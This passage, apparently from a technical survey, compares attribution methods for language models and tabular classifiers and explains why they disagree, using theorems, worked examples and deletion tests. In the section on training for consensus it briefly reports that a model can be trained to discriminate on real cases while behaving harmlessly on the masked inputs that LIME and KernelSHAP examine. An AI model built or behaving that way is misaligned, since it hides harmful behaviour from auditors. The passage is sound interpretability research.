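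The conflict appears more moderate on the other measures. Rank correlations with other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP. Feature agreement reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient × input, compared with 0.25 expected by chance.

Krishna and colleagues also found more disagreement on text than on tabular data, and suggest that disagreement may grow with the number of features. Part of this is arithmetic, because the agreement expected by chance falls as the number of features rises. For the seven features in one of their tables, chance alone gives a rank agreement of 0.14. But the methods also conflicted seriously on tabular data. For a neural network that predicted whether defendants were at high risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants.

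In a study of how people choose between conflicting explanations, 25 researchers and engineers compared pairs of explanations for this network. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgment about plausibility rather than faithfulness.

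The study's best-known figure is that 86% of responses relied on arbitrary heuristics or gave no way to resolve a disagreement. It comes from the 14 participants who had encountered disagreement between methods in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, such as using a favourite method. Five had no answer, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is tiny, but no participant described an established procedure.

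### Lower agreement on transformers

Transformers are the type of network behind BERT and today's chatbots. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared attribution methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and on an LSTM that reads in both directions. They used two sets of film reviews and three sets of sentence pairs, with 500 texts from each. Their results, as Kendall correlations over all the words, covered these ranges across the five datasets:

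| Methods compared | DistilBERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.21 to 0.65 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 to 0.22 | 0.25 to 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.39 to 0.55 | 0.65 to 0.97 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.22 to 0.81 |

DeepLIFT divides up the difference between two runs, much as DeltaTrace does. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, and both are meant to approximate Shapley values. On DistilBERT, the two SHAP methods each agreed moderately with the method they build on but hardly at all with each other. A Kendall correlation of 0.1 means that two methods put 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

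Correlations over all the words can make two explanations look more different than they are. In one film review, nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", yet the average correlation between methods was 0.01. Most words have little effect on the prediction, so their ranking is partly noise, but it counts as much as the ranking of the important words.

*Behind the \[MASK\]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026) also found only partial agreement between Integrated Gradients and Partition SHAP, which it applied to a BERT model that detects dementia from transcripts of people describing a picture. It compared the two methods on the ten words with the highest average Integrated Gradients scores and the ten with the lowest. The rank correlation was 0.362, and the methods gave the same sign to 11 of the 20 words, about what chance would produce.

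With only 20 words, a correlation of 0.362 could easily arise by chance. It also measures agreement between averages over many transcripts, so agreement on any single prediction could be higher or lower. The Integrated Gradients scores were averaged over five training runs of the model, while the SHAP scores came from one, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences between the trained models.

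All these measurements come from classifiers. In Nguyen's experiment with a model that writes text, changing only the score considerably altered the ranking of the tokens, so two methods that also differ in other ways could easily agree even less.

### Six causes and how to test for them

Two methods can disagree for several reasons, most of them unrelated to which method is better. One can test each reason by changing a single choice and keeping the rest fixed.

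| What may differ | Test |
|---|---|
| The score being explained | Run one method on the other method's score |
| The baseline | Give both methods the same replacement |
| The summary of interactions | Calculate both summaries from the same masked runs |
| Local slope or full removal | Move a word part of the way to the baseline, then all the way |
| The units of text | Divide the text into the same pieces for both methods |
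| Estimation error | Repeat each method with new random samples and with more runs |

If changing a choice makes the two explanations match, that choice matters for this input. Some of these tests need almost no extra computation. For instance, one set of leave-one-out runs gives the results for both a logit and a probability.

One can test whether the local slope matches the effect of removing a word by taking a small step toward the baseline and scaling up the change in score. For the curved function $1-(1-x)^2$ at $x = 1$, moving 1% of the way to a baseline of zero lowers the score by 0.0001, which multiplied by 100 gives an estimated total effect of 0.01. A 10% step, scaled up by 10, gives an estimate of 0.1, while the full step lowers the score by 1. If all three numbers had been about equal, the local slope would have been a good estimate of the effect of removal.

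Comparing scores for different units of text takes more care. Suppose one method scores "Hous" and "ton" separately and another scores "Houston" as one word. With Integrated Gradients, we can add the scores for the two tokens, because merging them does not change the path. For leave-one-out and Shapley values, we have to recalculate with the merged word, as the "kicked the bucket" example showed.

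Krishna and colleagues measured how closely methods agreed on images. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored patches of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. (SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.) The researchers suggest that the size of the scored units may affect agreement. However, the two pairs also used different methods, so a proper test would use the same two methods on both patches and pixels.

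Estimation error limits how closely two methods can agree. If two runs of a sampling method with different random seeds correlate at only 0.6, two different methods with that much noise would also correlate at about 0.6, even if their exact scores were identical. A method's correlation with itself across seeds is therefore a better benchmark for agreement between methods than a perfect correlation of 1.

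Changing one choice at a time does not always identify a single cause, because the choices can interact just as words do. Take the four versions of "Not bad" again, and suppose that the exponentials of all the other logits add up to 20 in each version. The scores for "bad" are then:

| | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.5 | 0.090 |
| Shapley value | −0.25 | 0.025 |

Shapley values on the logit and leave-one-out on the probability give "bad" different signs. Computing the Shapley values on the probability instead removes the conflict, and so does replacing them with leave-one-out on the logit. Either change is enough on its own, so neither difference can be singled out as the real cause.

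### How much the baseline explains

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, argue that most of the disagreement comes from different baselines. They trained neural networks on artificial data, where they knew the true effect of every input.

In one paper's introductory example, the output is the sum of four inputs, one of them squared, plus noise. The first input averages 0 and the second averages 2. When the first is 1 and the second is 2, their ideal scores with a baseline of zero are 1 and 2, so the second input seems more important. With the averages as the baseline, the scores are 1 and 0, so the first input seems more important.

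The ranking has flipped, but the two explanations contain much the same information. The second input's score is always exactly 2 points lower with the average as the baseline, so its two sets of scores have a correlation of 1 across many cases. Koenen and Wright measured agreement this way. Krishna and colleagues and Neely and colleagues had ranked different features within a single case, and such shifts can change those rankings.

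The simulations used 12 inputs, 200 repetitions and 1,000 test cases per repetition. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, with the averages as their baseline, tracked the true effects closely, as did methods that average over many baselines. Gradient × input did about as well when the effects were linear and the data were centred on zero, but it was unreliable for curved effects. Plain gradients failed almost completely. A linear effect has the same slope in every case, so the slope can't be used to distinguish large contributions from small ones.

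But plain gradients did very well in another test. The researchers gave a network 20 inputs, only ten of which affected the outcome, and checked whether each method ranked those ten highest. For linear effects and for categories, the plain gradient separated the two groups almost perfectly, better than Integrated Gradients with the average as its baseline. An important input whose value is average should score zero against that baseline, but its gradient is still steep. So a method that measures contributions badly can still be good at identifying which inputs the model uses.

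In all the simulations the true effects add up, so the results support the claim about baselines only for data of this kind. If a model has no interactions, each word's effect is the same in every context, so leave-one-out, the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients must give identical scores when they share a baseline. The simulations therefore leave out interactions, which are one of the main causes of disagreement in language. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they did not study interactions or correlated inputs, and suggest studying interactions in future work.

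The results on DistilBERT also suggest that methods disagree for reasons other than their baselines. Neely and colleagues used padding tokens as the baseline wherever a method needed one, yet the correlations between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were only 0.05 to 0.22. The two methods treat interactions and curved effects differently, which could explain the low correlations, but so could numerical error.

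### Different neighbourhoods

A more general explanation treats every attribution as an approximation of the model, a function-approximation perspective that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits to Han and colleagues. On this view, a method replaces the model with a much simpler formula that fits it in some neighbourhood of the input, and the word scores are the numbers in that formula. Two methods can fit the model equally well and still disagree, because they fit it in different neighbourhoods.

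"Not bad" makes this easy to see. Suppose we create masked versions by keeping each word with probability $q$ and fit one fixed amount per word, as LIME does with equal weights. The best-fitting amount for "bad" is

$$-2 + 3.5q$$

On its own, "bad" lowers the score by 2. When "not" is also present, which happens with probability $q$, the interaction adds 3.5.

| Chance of keeping each word | Score of "bad" | Versions that dominate the fit |
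|---|---|---|
| Close to 100% | 1.5 | Full review with at most one word missing |
| 90% | 1.15 | Mostly the full review |
| 50% | −0.25 | All four versions equally |
| Close to 0% | −2 | Empty review with at most one word added |

The sign changes when $q$ is 4/7, or about 57%. ContextCite removes about half of the sentences at a time, while MExGen removes only a few pieces. If a sentence interacts with the rest of a document as "bad" does with "not", the two methods could therefore give it opposite signs, each correct for the amount of text that method removes.

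Without the interaction, the score of "bad" would be −2 for every value of $q$. The choice of settings explains why the methods' scores differ, but the size of the difference depends on how far the model departs from a simple sum of word effects. If two summaries of the same masked runs differ sharply, at least one word's effect must depend on its context. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore goes too far when it states that disagreement between methods with different settings reflects the choices and not the model.

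### The right phrase but a different word

Methods sometimes disagree only about which word in a phrase gets the credit. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) studied six methods on a DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They looked at the four words that each method scored highest.

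The methods differed systematically in the kinds of words they ranked highest. Punctuation marks made up about 10% of the top words for gradient × input and two versions of Integrated Gradients, but not for the other methods. The researchers doubt that the model was using punctuation as a clue, since each input normally has two sentences that both end in a full stop. They suggest that these methods may detect roughly where the important information is without identifying the exact word.

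The clearest example involves short noun phrases such as "the ships". Of 1,963 such phrases that both the plain gradient and gradient × input had marked as important, the plain gradient picked the noun in 99%. In almost half of those cases, gradient × input picked "the" or another determiner. A word-by-word comparison counts this as a conflict even though both methods point to the same phrase.

Kamp and colleagues therefore also compared methods by phrase. They let the number of top words vary from text to text and scored agreement on a scale where 0.5 means no overlap and 1 complete overlap. The average score between two methods was 0.61 for words and 0.69 for phrases. If two methods select the same number of items and share a fraction $o$ of them, the score is $1/(2-o)$, so the methods shared roughly 36% of the words and 55% of the phrases.

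Most of this improvement may be due to chance, because a text has fewer phrases than words, so random selections overlap more often. The researchers compare their results with random values of 0.54 for words and 0.57 for phrases, but those values assume four selected words per text, and some methods selected far more. A stricter check compares each method with a shuffled copy of its own scores. Averaging the published results over the six methods gives a chance level of 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases. The methods beat this level by about 0.03 for both words and phrases.

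Agreement varied widely around that average. Partition SHAP and LIME agreed at 0.82 on phrases, compared with 0.64 and 0.65 for their shuffled copies, while Integrated Gradients did not agree with any other method more than its shuffled copy did. When the researchers set the cut-off from positive scores only, which left fewer words per text, every method showed more agreement than its shuffled copy. The noun phrases are still good evidence that some disagreement is about individual words. That hardly matters for many purposes, but if the phrase is "not bad", a user will want to know which word the model relied on.

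### A protocol for conflicting explanations

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a short procedure for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same score and use the same units.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses a larger budget.
4. Call it a substantive disagreement only if these checks find no difference that could explain it.

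The steps are in this order because the first two often require only reading the settings, and they would settle many reported conflicts. The survey's example compares plain gradients with KernelSHAP, which compute such different quantities that agreement would be surprising.

The settings include display choices. A heat map may show absolute values, cut off extreme scores or rescale them so that the largest is always 1. If one map shows signs and another does not, "bad" may be blue in the first and dark red in the second even though the scores are identical. The survey recommends reporting all such changes.

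The dementia study illustrates the procedure well. Both methods explained the probability of dementia, and the researchers processed the words the same way for both, so the first step finds no obvious problem. The next things to check are whether both methods used the same baseline and whether the results change when both explain the same training run. Partition SHAP was limited to 500 evaluations, so repeating it with several thousand would show how much of the conflict is due to sampling error.

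Leave-one-out and the Shapley value can pass the first three steps and still give the word "bad" opposite signs. Such a conflict is substantive in the survey's sense, but neither method is wrong. The next step is to measure the interactions. For a short review, one can run every masked version, and for a longer text, one can test the words on which the methods disagree most. If two methods have the same definition and settings, however, their exact scores must be equal, so any remaining difference points to numerical error or a software fault.

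### Is agreement a sign of quality?

People tend to trust methods that highlight the same words. This reasoning strongly influenced the debate about attention weights, the numbers that determine how much information one position takes from another. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights do not explain predictions, partly because the weights correlated only weakly with leave-one-out and gradient scores. Other researchers then presented higher correlations as evidence that they had improved attention-based explanations.

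Neely and colleagues give three reasons to abandon this test. Established methods barely agree on transformers, so none of them can serve as the standard. Two explanations can highlight the same important words and still have a correlation near zero. There may also be no single ideal ranking, especially when the model compares two sentences and the evidence lies in how their words relate.

Their alternative is to try several methods and have people judge which explanations match human intuition for the task. This would test whether an explanation is plausible more than whether it is faithful to the model. People could prefer a false explanation that looks right to one that correctly shows the model using an unexpected shortcut.

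Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an explanation supported by most methods is more likely to be faithful, just as a scientific result is more credible when different kinds of experiment confirm it. On this basis, they speculate that gradient × input and Integrated Gradients were among the less faithful methods in their study. They also warn that some methods agree simply because they have similar designs.

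The comparison with science works only if the methods try to measure the same thing and make different mistakes. Five methods that all replace words with the same mask share that mask's side effects, so their agreement is little evidence about those effects. Agreement is more informative when the methods differ in whatever the user is worried about, such as the choice of replacement.

### Averaging methods and training for consensus

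Another response to disagreement is to combine several explanations into one. Kamp and colleagues mention schemes for doing this by Roy and colleagues and by Pirie and colleagues. Averaging reduces random error, because the average of many noisy estimates of the same number is closer to the truth than a typical single estimate.

The average is much harder to interpret when the methods measure different things. For "Not bad", the average of leave-one-out and the Shapley value is 2.125 for "not" and 0.625 for "bad". These scores don't add up to the total of 1, and they don't give the effect of deleting either word. They weight a word's effect when it is added last at 75% and its effect when it is added first at 25%. That is a valid summary, but it is hard to think of a question that calls for those weights.

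The result also depends on which methods are averaged. If someone averages leave-one-out with four variants of the gradient, the gradient variants make up 80% of the average. Averaging a logit score with a probability score requires another choice, which is how to rescale them. Averaging over baselines from a known collection of texts is easier to defend because the result has a clear meaning, namely the word's effect compared with a typical text from that collection.

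One could also train the model so that its explanations agree, by adding a penalty whenever two methods rank the words differently. The simplest way to reduce the penalty is to make the model rely less on interactions between words, since methods with the same baseline agree when the words' effects just add up. If the task allows it, such a model may be easier to explain. But a model needs an interaction to process "not bad" correctly, so a strong penalty could make it less accurate. As with counterfactual training, the explanations would also describe only the retrained model.

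More worryingly, a model trained for consensus could learn to respond to masked text in a way that makes LIME and KernelSHAP agree, while its predictions on ordinary text stay the same. Both methods test a model on altered inputs that rarely occur in real data. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Slack and colleagues showed that someone can train a model that discriminates on real cases but behaves harmlessly on these altered inputs, so that neither method reveals the discrimination. Training for consensus could have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

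## Can any one method be right for every purpose?

Even if every method gives the same scores, those scores may not be enough to answer a particular question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. They proved that if the model could be any member of a sufficiently rich class, scores from these methods do not guarantee a better-than-random prediction of how the model's output would respond to a change in one feature. A guarantee would require strong further assumptions.

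Bilodeau and colleagues show that SHAP has both completeness and linearity, and that Integrated Gradients does too if the model is smooth enough. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) incorrectly describes their result as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist.

### The conditions of the theorem

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output on the baseline.
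- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. (Unlike the Shapley axiom of the same name, this condition covers only models without interactions.)
- **A rich class of models:** for any behaviour near the input that someone might ask about, the class contains models that behave that way there and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.
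- **A distant baseline:** the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.

In a model without interactions, completeness and linearity allow only one score for feature $j$:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$$

Here $f_j$ is the feature's own function, $x_j$ is the feature's actual value and $X_j$ is its baseline value. With a single distant baseline, the score depends on the function's values at $x_j$ and $X_j$, not on its shape near $x_j$.

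### Same score, opposite behaviour

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants partly by income. Let 0 stand for the average income, which serves as the baseline, and 1 for one applicant's income. The applicant wants to know whether earning slightly more would raise the score. Here are four invented models, each of which follows straight lines between the points shown:

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 1 | Score at 1.2 | Attribution to income |
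|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 2.2 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Earning more helps under model A and hurts under model B, but income gets 2 points in both. If the other features have no effect, the two complete lists of scores are identical. Suppose a rule, given this list, outputs "earn more" with probability $r$. It is right about A with probability $r$ and about B with probability $1-r$. These probabilities add up to 1 for any rule, so no rule does better than a coin toss on average across the two models.

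The theorem generalises this example. Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of a correct answer when the model has one behaviour or the other, each taken for the worst-case model. For any rule that uses only the scores,

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

For any two behaviours someone might want to tell apart, there are two models that differ in exactly that way and still get the same scores. One can build such a pair by adjusting the models' straight-line segments away from the input until the scores match. This is a stronger result than some different models sharing the same scores, which is expected because any summary of a model leaves something out.

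The same problem affects the search for spurious features, which a model should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray. A score near zero does not show that the model ignores a feature, although people often assume it does. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this assumption about eligibility criteria. In model C, income gets a score of 0 even though small changes in income affect the output. Nor does a large score show that small changes in a feature affect the output, since income gets a score of 2 in model D, where small changes have no effect.

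### Does this happen with ordinary models?

The theorem concerns worst cases, and a trained model may be much better behaved than B or C. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. They took models of the form $ax^n - x$, drew $a$ from a normal distribution and calculated that the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. However, their calculation requires a baseline that averages zero, a condition missing from the stated result. With $n = 2$ and a baseline fixed at 0.9, which meets the stated conditions, the signs disagree only about 1% of the time, because a baseline near the input makes the score a much better guide to small changes.

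They also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each test example, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then checked whether the attributions could predict which direction raised the output more, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

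These results show that the problem also occurs in models that were not specially constructed, though none of the datasets contained text. The results also reflect the choice of task. It concerned small changes to the input, which favors methods that examine nearby inputs, whereas SHAP compares the input with typical examples from the whole dataset.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. The loan applicant could enter a higher income and see what happens to the score.

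This can take many runs when the question covers a whole range of changes. Suppose we want to know whether the output ever responds by at least $\varepsilon$ when a feature changes by up to $\delta$, and the output cannot change faster than a rate $L$. If we try $n$ random changes, the formula for the chance of detecting a response is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, each run has a 40% chance of success, so five runs detect a response 92% of the time. If ten features can change together, the chance per run falls to 0.4¹⁰, about 1 in 10,000, and 90% detection takes about 22,000 runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no procedure for choosing the inputs can do much better.

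The search can take even more tries than this, because the formula assumes that the region where the output responds lies well inside the range being tested. If the response peaks in a corner, where all ten features change as much as possible, a random try can be up to 1,024 times less likely to find it.

The test also relies on knowing $L$, which attribution does not. Knowing $L$ would not fix the attributions, though, because the counterexamples can also satisfy such a limit.

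### What the theorem leaves open

The 2 points attributed to income in models A and B correctly measure how much higher the output is at the applicant's income than at the average income. This score is the right answer for someone who wants to know how the applicant differs from the average, but it is a mistake to treat it as a prediction about a small pay rise.

Attribution methods can answer other narrow questions. The gradient gives the direction of the effect of a small enough change, though how small depends on the model. Most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour correctly. The theorem also covers only the marginal version of SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but have not proved one.

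The theorem does not explain why methods disagree, either. In the proof, every complete and linear method gives the same scores to both models, so all of them are equally uninformative about the change. When Integrated Gradients is not complete in practice, as Nguyen found, the theorem does not apply to the computed scores, but that does not make them more useful.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines how much an explanation reveals about the model as a whole. It starts with all the functions that could have produced a given prediction, then keeps only those that would also have produced the same explanation. The explanation counts as informative if the remaining set is less complex, measured by how well its functions can fit random noise. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any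 differentiable function, but informative if it is known to have gentle slopes and little curvature. SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow.

This is consistent with the success of gradients on very small changes, because a slope can be correct at one point while placing almost no limits on the model's behavior elsewhere. Günther and colleagues go too far when they conclude that such explanations provide no tangible information about complex models. By their own definitions, an explanation can rule out some functions without making the remaining set less complex. More usefully, they suggest that a developer could guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input, or disclose limits on how sharply the model can change.

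### From numbers to words

A word has no values slightly above or below it, so the theorem does not apply directly to text. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof would work for discrete features with more than a few possible values, but they do not write it out. To see the argument for methods that mask words, suppose two models give identical outputs for "Not bad" with neither word, either word or both words masked, but one gives "Not terrible" a logit of 0.8 and the other gives it −3. "Bad" has the same leave-one-out score and the same Shapley value in both models, because neither calculation runs the model on "Not terrible". The scores therefore cannot show how either model's output would have changed if the reviewer had written "terrible" instead.

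Leave-one-out is not complete, so the theorem as stated does not cover it. But the proof uses only models without interactions, and for those models leave-one-out agrees with the complete methods if the baseline is the same. The argument from models A and B therefore applies to leave-one-out too.

Leave-one-out is still exact for the replacement it uses, and trying a different replacement takes only one more run of the model. But trying every pair of tokens from BERT's vocabulary at two positions would take about 930 million runs.

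Integrated Gradients works with embeddings, which are continuous, so the theorem fits it more closely. But few people want to know what happens if one number in an embedding rises slightly. It is also unclear how often trained language models behave like the counterexamples. A model that has learned that "bad" and "terrible" have similar meanings may well treat them alike, and the theorem does not assume that kind of structure.

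### When equally good models rely on different features

Caraker and colleagues study a different problem, which arises when features are collinear, or strongly correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Two lending models may be equally accurate even though one relies more on income and the other on the ratio. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

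The paper considers rankings of features by their overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP values across a dataset. It defines three properties, two of which have different meanings from those used so far:

- A *faithful* ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- A *stable* ranking is the same for every model.
- A *complete* ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

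No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if two models order the same pair of features differently. A complete ranking has to put either income or the debt ratio first. If it is also stable, it uses that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

This conflict is between models rather than explanation methods. Sorting a single model's importance scores gives a faithful ranking, so each of the two lending models can have its own correct ranking. The result does not explain why LIME and Integrated Gradients disagree about the same model. It also cannot help us choose between them, because its definition of "faithful" takes the importance scores as given.

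The assumption that models will rank the features differently is plausible if the features are interchangeable in the data. Swapping them inside a model then produces an equally accurate model with the reverse ranking. But correlation alone is not enough. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 models on breast cancer data and measured how often two models ranked a pair of features differently. The rankings differed 48% of the time for two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98, but only 2% of the time for another pair with a correlation of 0.82 and clearly different importance.

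The paper also claims that standard training on correlated features must produce both orders. The argument depends on a step that the researchers call informal. They checked the core theorem with proof-verification software, but this cannot show that real models meet the theorem's assumptions. It is also unclear how different two features must be for models to agree on their order. Two simulations both used a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 in the features' true effects. Models disagreed 48% of the time in the first simulation and never in the second. The paper relies on the second to conclude that there is a sharp threshold.

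The evidence that rankings vary between models is stronger. Across 20 neural networks trained on the breast cancer data, 87% of feature pairs had an unstable order, meaning that it reversed in more than 10% of comparisons. Recalculating one network's scores 20 times with different random samples made only 11% of pairs unstable, so sampling error in the scores accounts for only a small part of the variation. Differences in the data may explain some of the rest, because the experiments generally used a new split into training and test data for each model. In a separate test with tree-based models, 37% of pairs were unstable when the split changed and 23% when it stayed the same.

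### Averaging over models

The proposed remedy, DASH, trains many models separately and averages their importance scores. Interchangeable features should end up with nearly equal averages, which the method reports as a tie. This makes the ranking more stable, but it no longer orders every feature.

Two interchangeable features will still have slightly different averages by chance, and another set of models could reverse their order. The paper therefore uses a significance test and recommends reporting a tie if the difference is not significant. But a difference can also fail the test because there are too few models. The paper recommends at least 25, yet for the two measures of tumour size, averages over 25 models still disagreed on the order 29.8% of the time. The rate fell to zero with 50 models, but this is probably an artefact, because the study had only 50 models for this test and every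 set of 50 would be the same. This pair needs about 120 models by the paper's formula.

The average describes what models trained in this way tend to rely on, rather than what any one model relies on. This is useful to someone studying the training process or deciding which data to collect. Caraker and colleagues also suggest using the average to tell people why a lender rejected them, but an applicant could reasonably object that one particular model made the decision and that the average may not describe that model. For debugging a model already in use, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting that model's own scores with a warning about instability.

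The same conflict can also arise with text and leave-one-out, since it requires only two models that rank the same features differently. Suppose "Hong" and "Kong" always occur together in the training data. One classifier may depend on "Hong" and another on "Kong". Masking each word in turn would then give opposite rankings, each correct for its own classifier. Averaging over 25 versions is feasible for a small classifier but takes far too much computation for a large chatbot. It would also do little to explain why the chatbot gave a particular answer, because only one of those versions produced it.

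## Can deletion tests show which explanation is right?

Many of the comparisons so far relied on deletion tests. If an explanation has found the words that matter, removing them should change the model's score a lot. A deletion test seems to measure faithfulness rather than plausibility because it needs no human judgement of which words look important. It does still require its designer to choose a replacement, a score and a way to summarise the results, just as a removal-based explanation does.

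### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes tokens in order, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and records the score after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty text and adds the tokens in the same order. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define each result as a sum over the steps. If $u_1, \dots, u_n$ is the order and $v$ is the value function, the sums are

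$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(D \setminus \{u_1,\dots,u_i\}), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v(\{u_1,\dots,u_i\})$$

A good explanation should have a low deletion sum, because the score falls early, and a high insertion sum, because the score rises early.

Suppose a model reads the review "Superb, wonderful, fun" and scores "Recommended" as the next word. It adds 6 points if the review contains "superb" or "wonderful", but the second of these words adds nothing more. "Fun" always adds 1 point, so the full review scores 7. "Superb" and "wonderful" are interchangeable, which leaves only three different orders to test:

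| Order | Scores during deletion | Sum (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Sum (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fun, superb, wonderful | 6, 6, 0 | 12 | 1, 7, 7 | 15 |
| superb, wonderful, fun | 7, 1, 0 | 8 | 6, 6, 7 | 19 |
| superb, fun, wonderful | 7, 6, 0 | 13 | 6, 7, 7 | 20 |

Leave-one-out gives "fun" 1 point and the other two words 0, which produces the order in the top row. The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 1, which produce the order in the middle row. The order in the bottom row does worst in the deletion test and best in the insertion test.

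The tests disagree because two of the words can substitute for each other. The model's score stays high until both are deleted, so the best deletion order removes them one after the other. During insertion, one of them is enough to raise the score, so the best order adds the other last. A method that gives interchangeable words equal attribution scores cannot rank "fun" between them, so it cannot produce the best insertion order here, however well it describes the model.

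### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Instead of following a whole curve, one can remove or keep a single set of important words. DeYoung and colleagues introduced two measures of this kind in 2020 with ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models. For a set of words $R$, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = v(D) - v(D \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = v(D) - v(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the important words are removed, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when only the important words remain, so it should be low, despite its name. ERASER uses the probability of the predicted label as the score.

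When the explanation is a single word from the example review, "fun" has a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 6, while "superb" has a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 1. Removing "superb" leaves the score unchanged, yet that word alone nearly produces the full score. Neither measure is wrong, but they rank the two words differently, so reporting only one of them means choosing which word counts as more important.

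The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, averages the drop in the score over several numbers of removed words:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[v(D) - v(D \setminus \{u_1,\dots,u_k\})\big]$$

Papers differ in details such as which removal steps they include, and these can change which explanation wins. On the example review, leave-one-out wins by 1 to 0 if the test stops after one word, but the Shapley order wins by 3 to 1 if it stops after two.

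AOPC values are also hard to compare between models. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, removing random tokens from story passages gave values from 0.23 to 0.42, depending on the model (omitting the minus signs they use for drops). A higher value may therefore reflect a more fragile model rather than a better explanation. For short texts, one could measure where each result falls between those of the worst and best possible deletion orders. The deletion sums for the example review run from 13 to 8, so leave-one-out, at 12, covers a fifth of the distance from the worst order to the best. For longer texts, finding the best order requires a search, because the number of orders grows even faster than the number of subsets.

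### The test that leave-one-out cannot lose

Consider the simplest deletion test, which replaces only the highest-ranked token and measures the drop in the score. If a method ranks token $i$ first, its result is

$$v(D) - v(D \setminus \{i\})$$

This is the leave-one-out score of token $i$. Leave-one-out ranks the token with the largest value first, so no other method can beat it if the test uses the same replacement and the same score. This result follows from the definition and is not evidence that the replacement was sensible. Any reason to suspect that masks distort leave-one-out scores is an equally good reason to doubt a test that uses masks.

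Leave-one-out loses this guarantee once the test removes several tokens, as the example review showed. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, suggest that Value Zeroing, which sets token representations to zero and measures the effect, should in theory be the upper bound in deletion and insertion tests of the predicted probability. This holds for a single removal of the same kind but not generally for a whole curve, because measuring tokens one at a time misses those that can substitute for each other. A longer test can still be circular. A program could try many removal orders and present the one with the lowest deletion sum as an explanation, which would beat every other method on that test by design.

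Removing every word separately takes many model runs, so a deletion test can reasonably be used to check whether a faster method finds roughly the same words. Huang and Chan report that Value Zeroing took about 45 seconds per film review on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, whereas their own method, Grad-ELLM, took about 0.3 seconds. If a fast method does nearly as well in the test, it may be a good substitute for a slow one. The test then measures how well one calculation approximates another, which is useful but doesn't establish faithfulness.

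### How the replacement picks the winner

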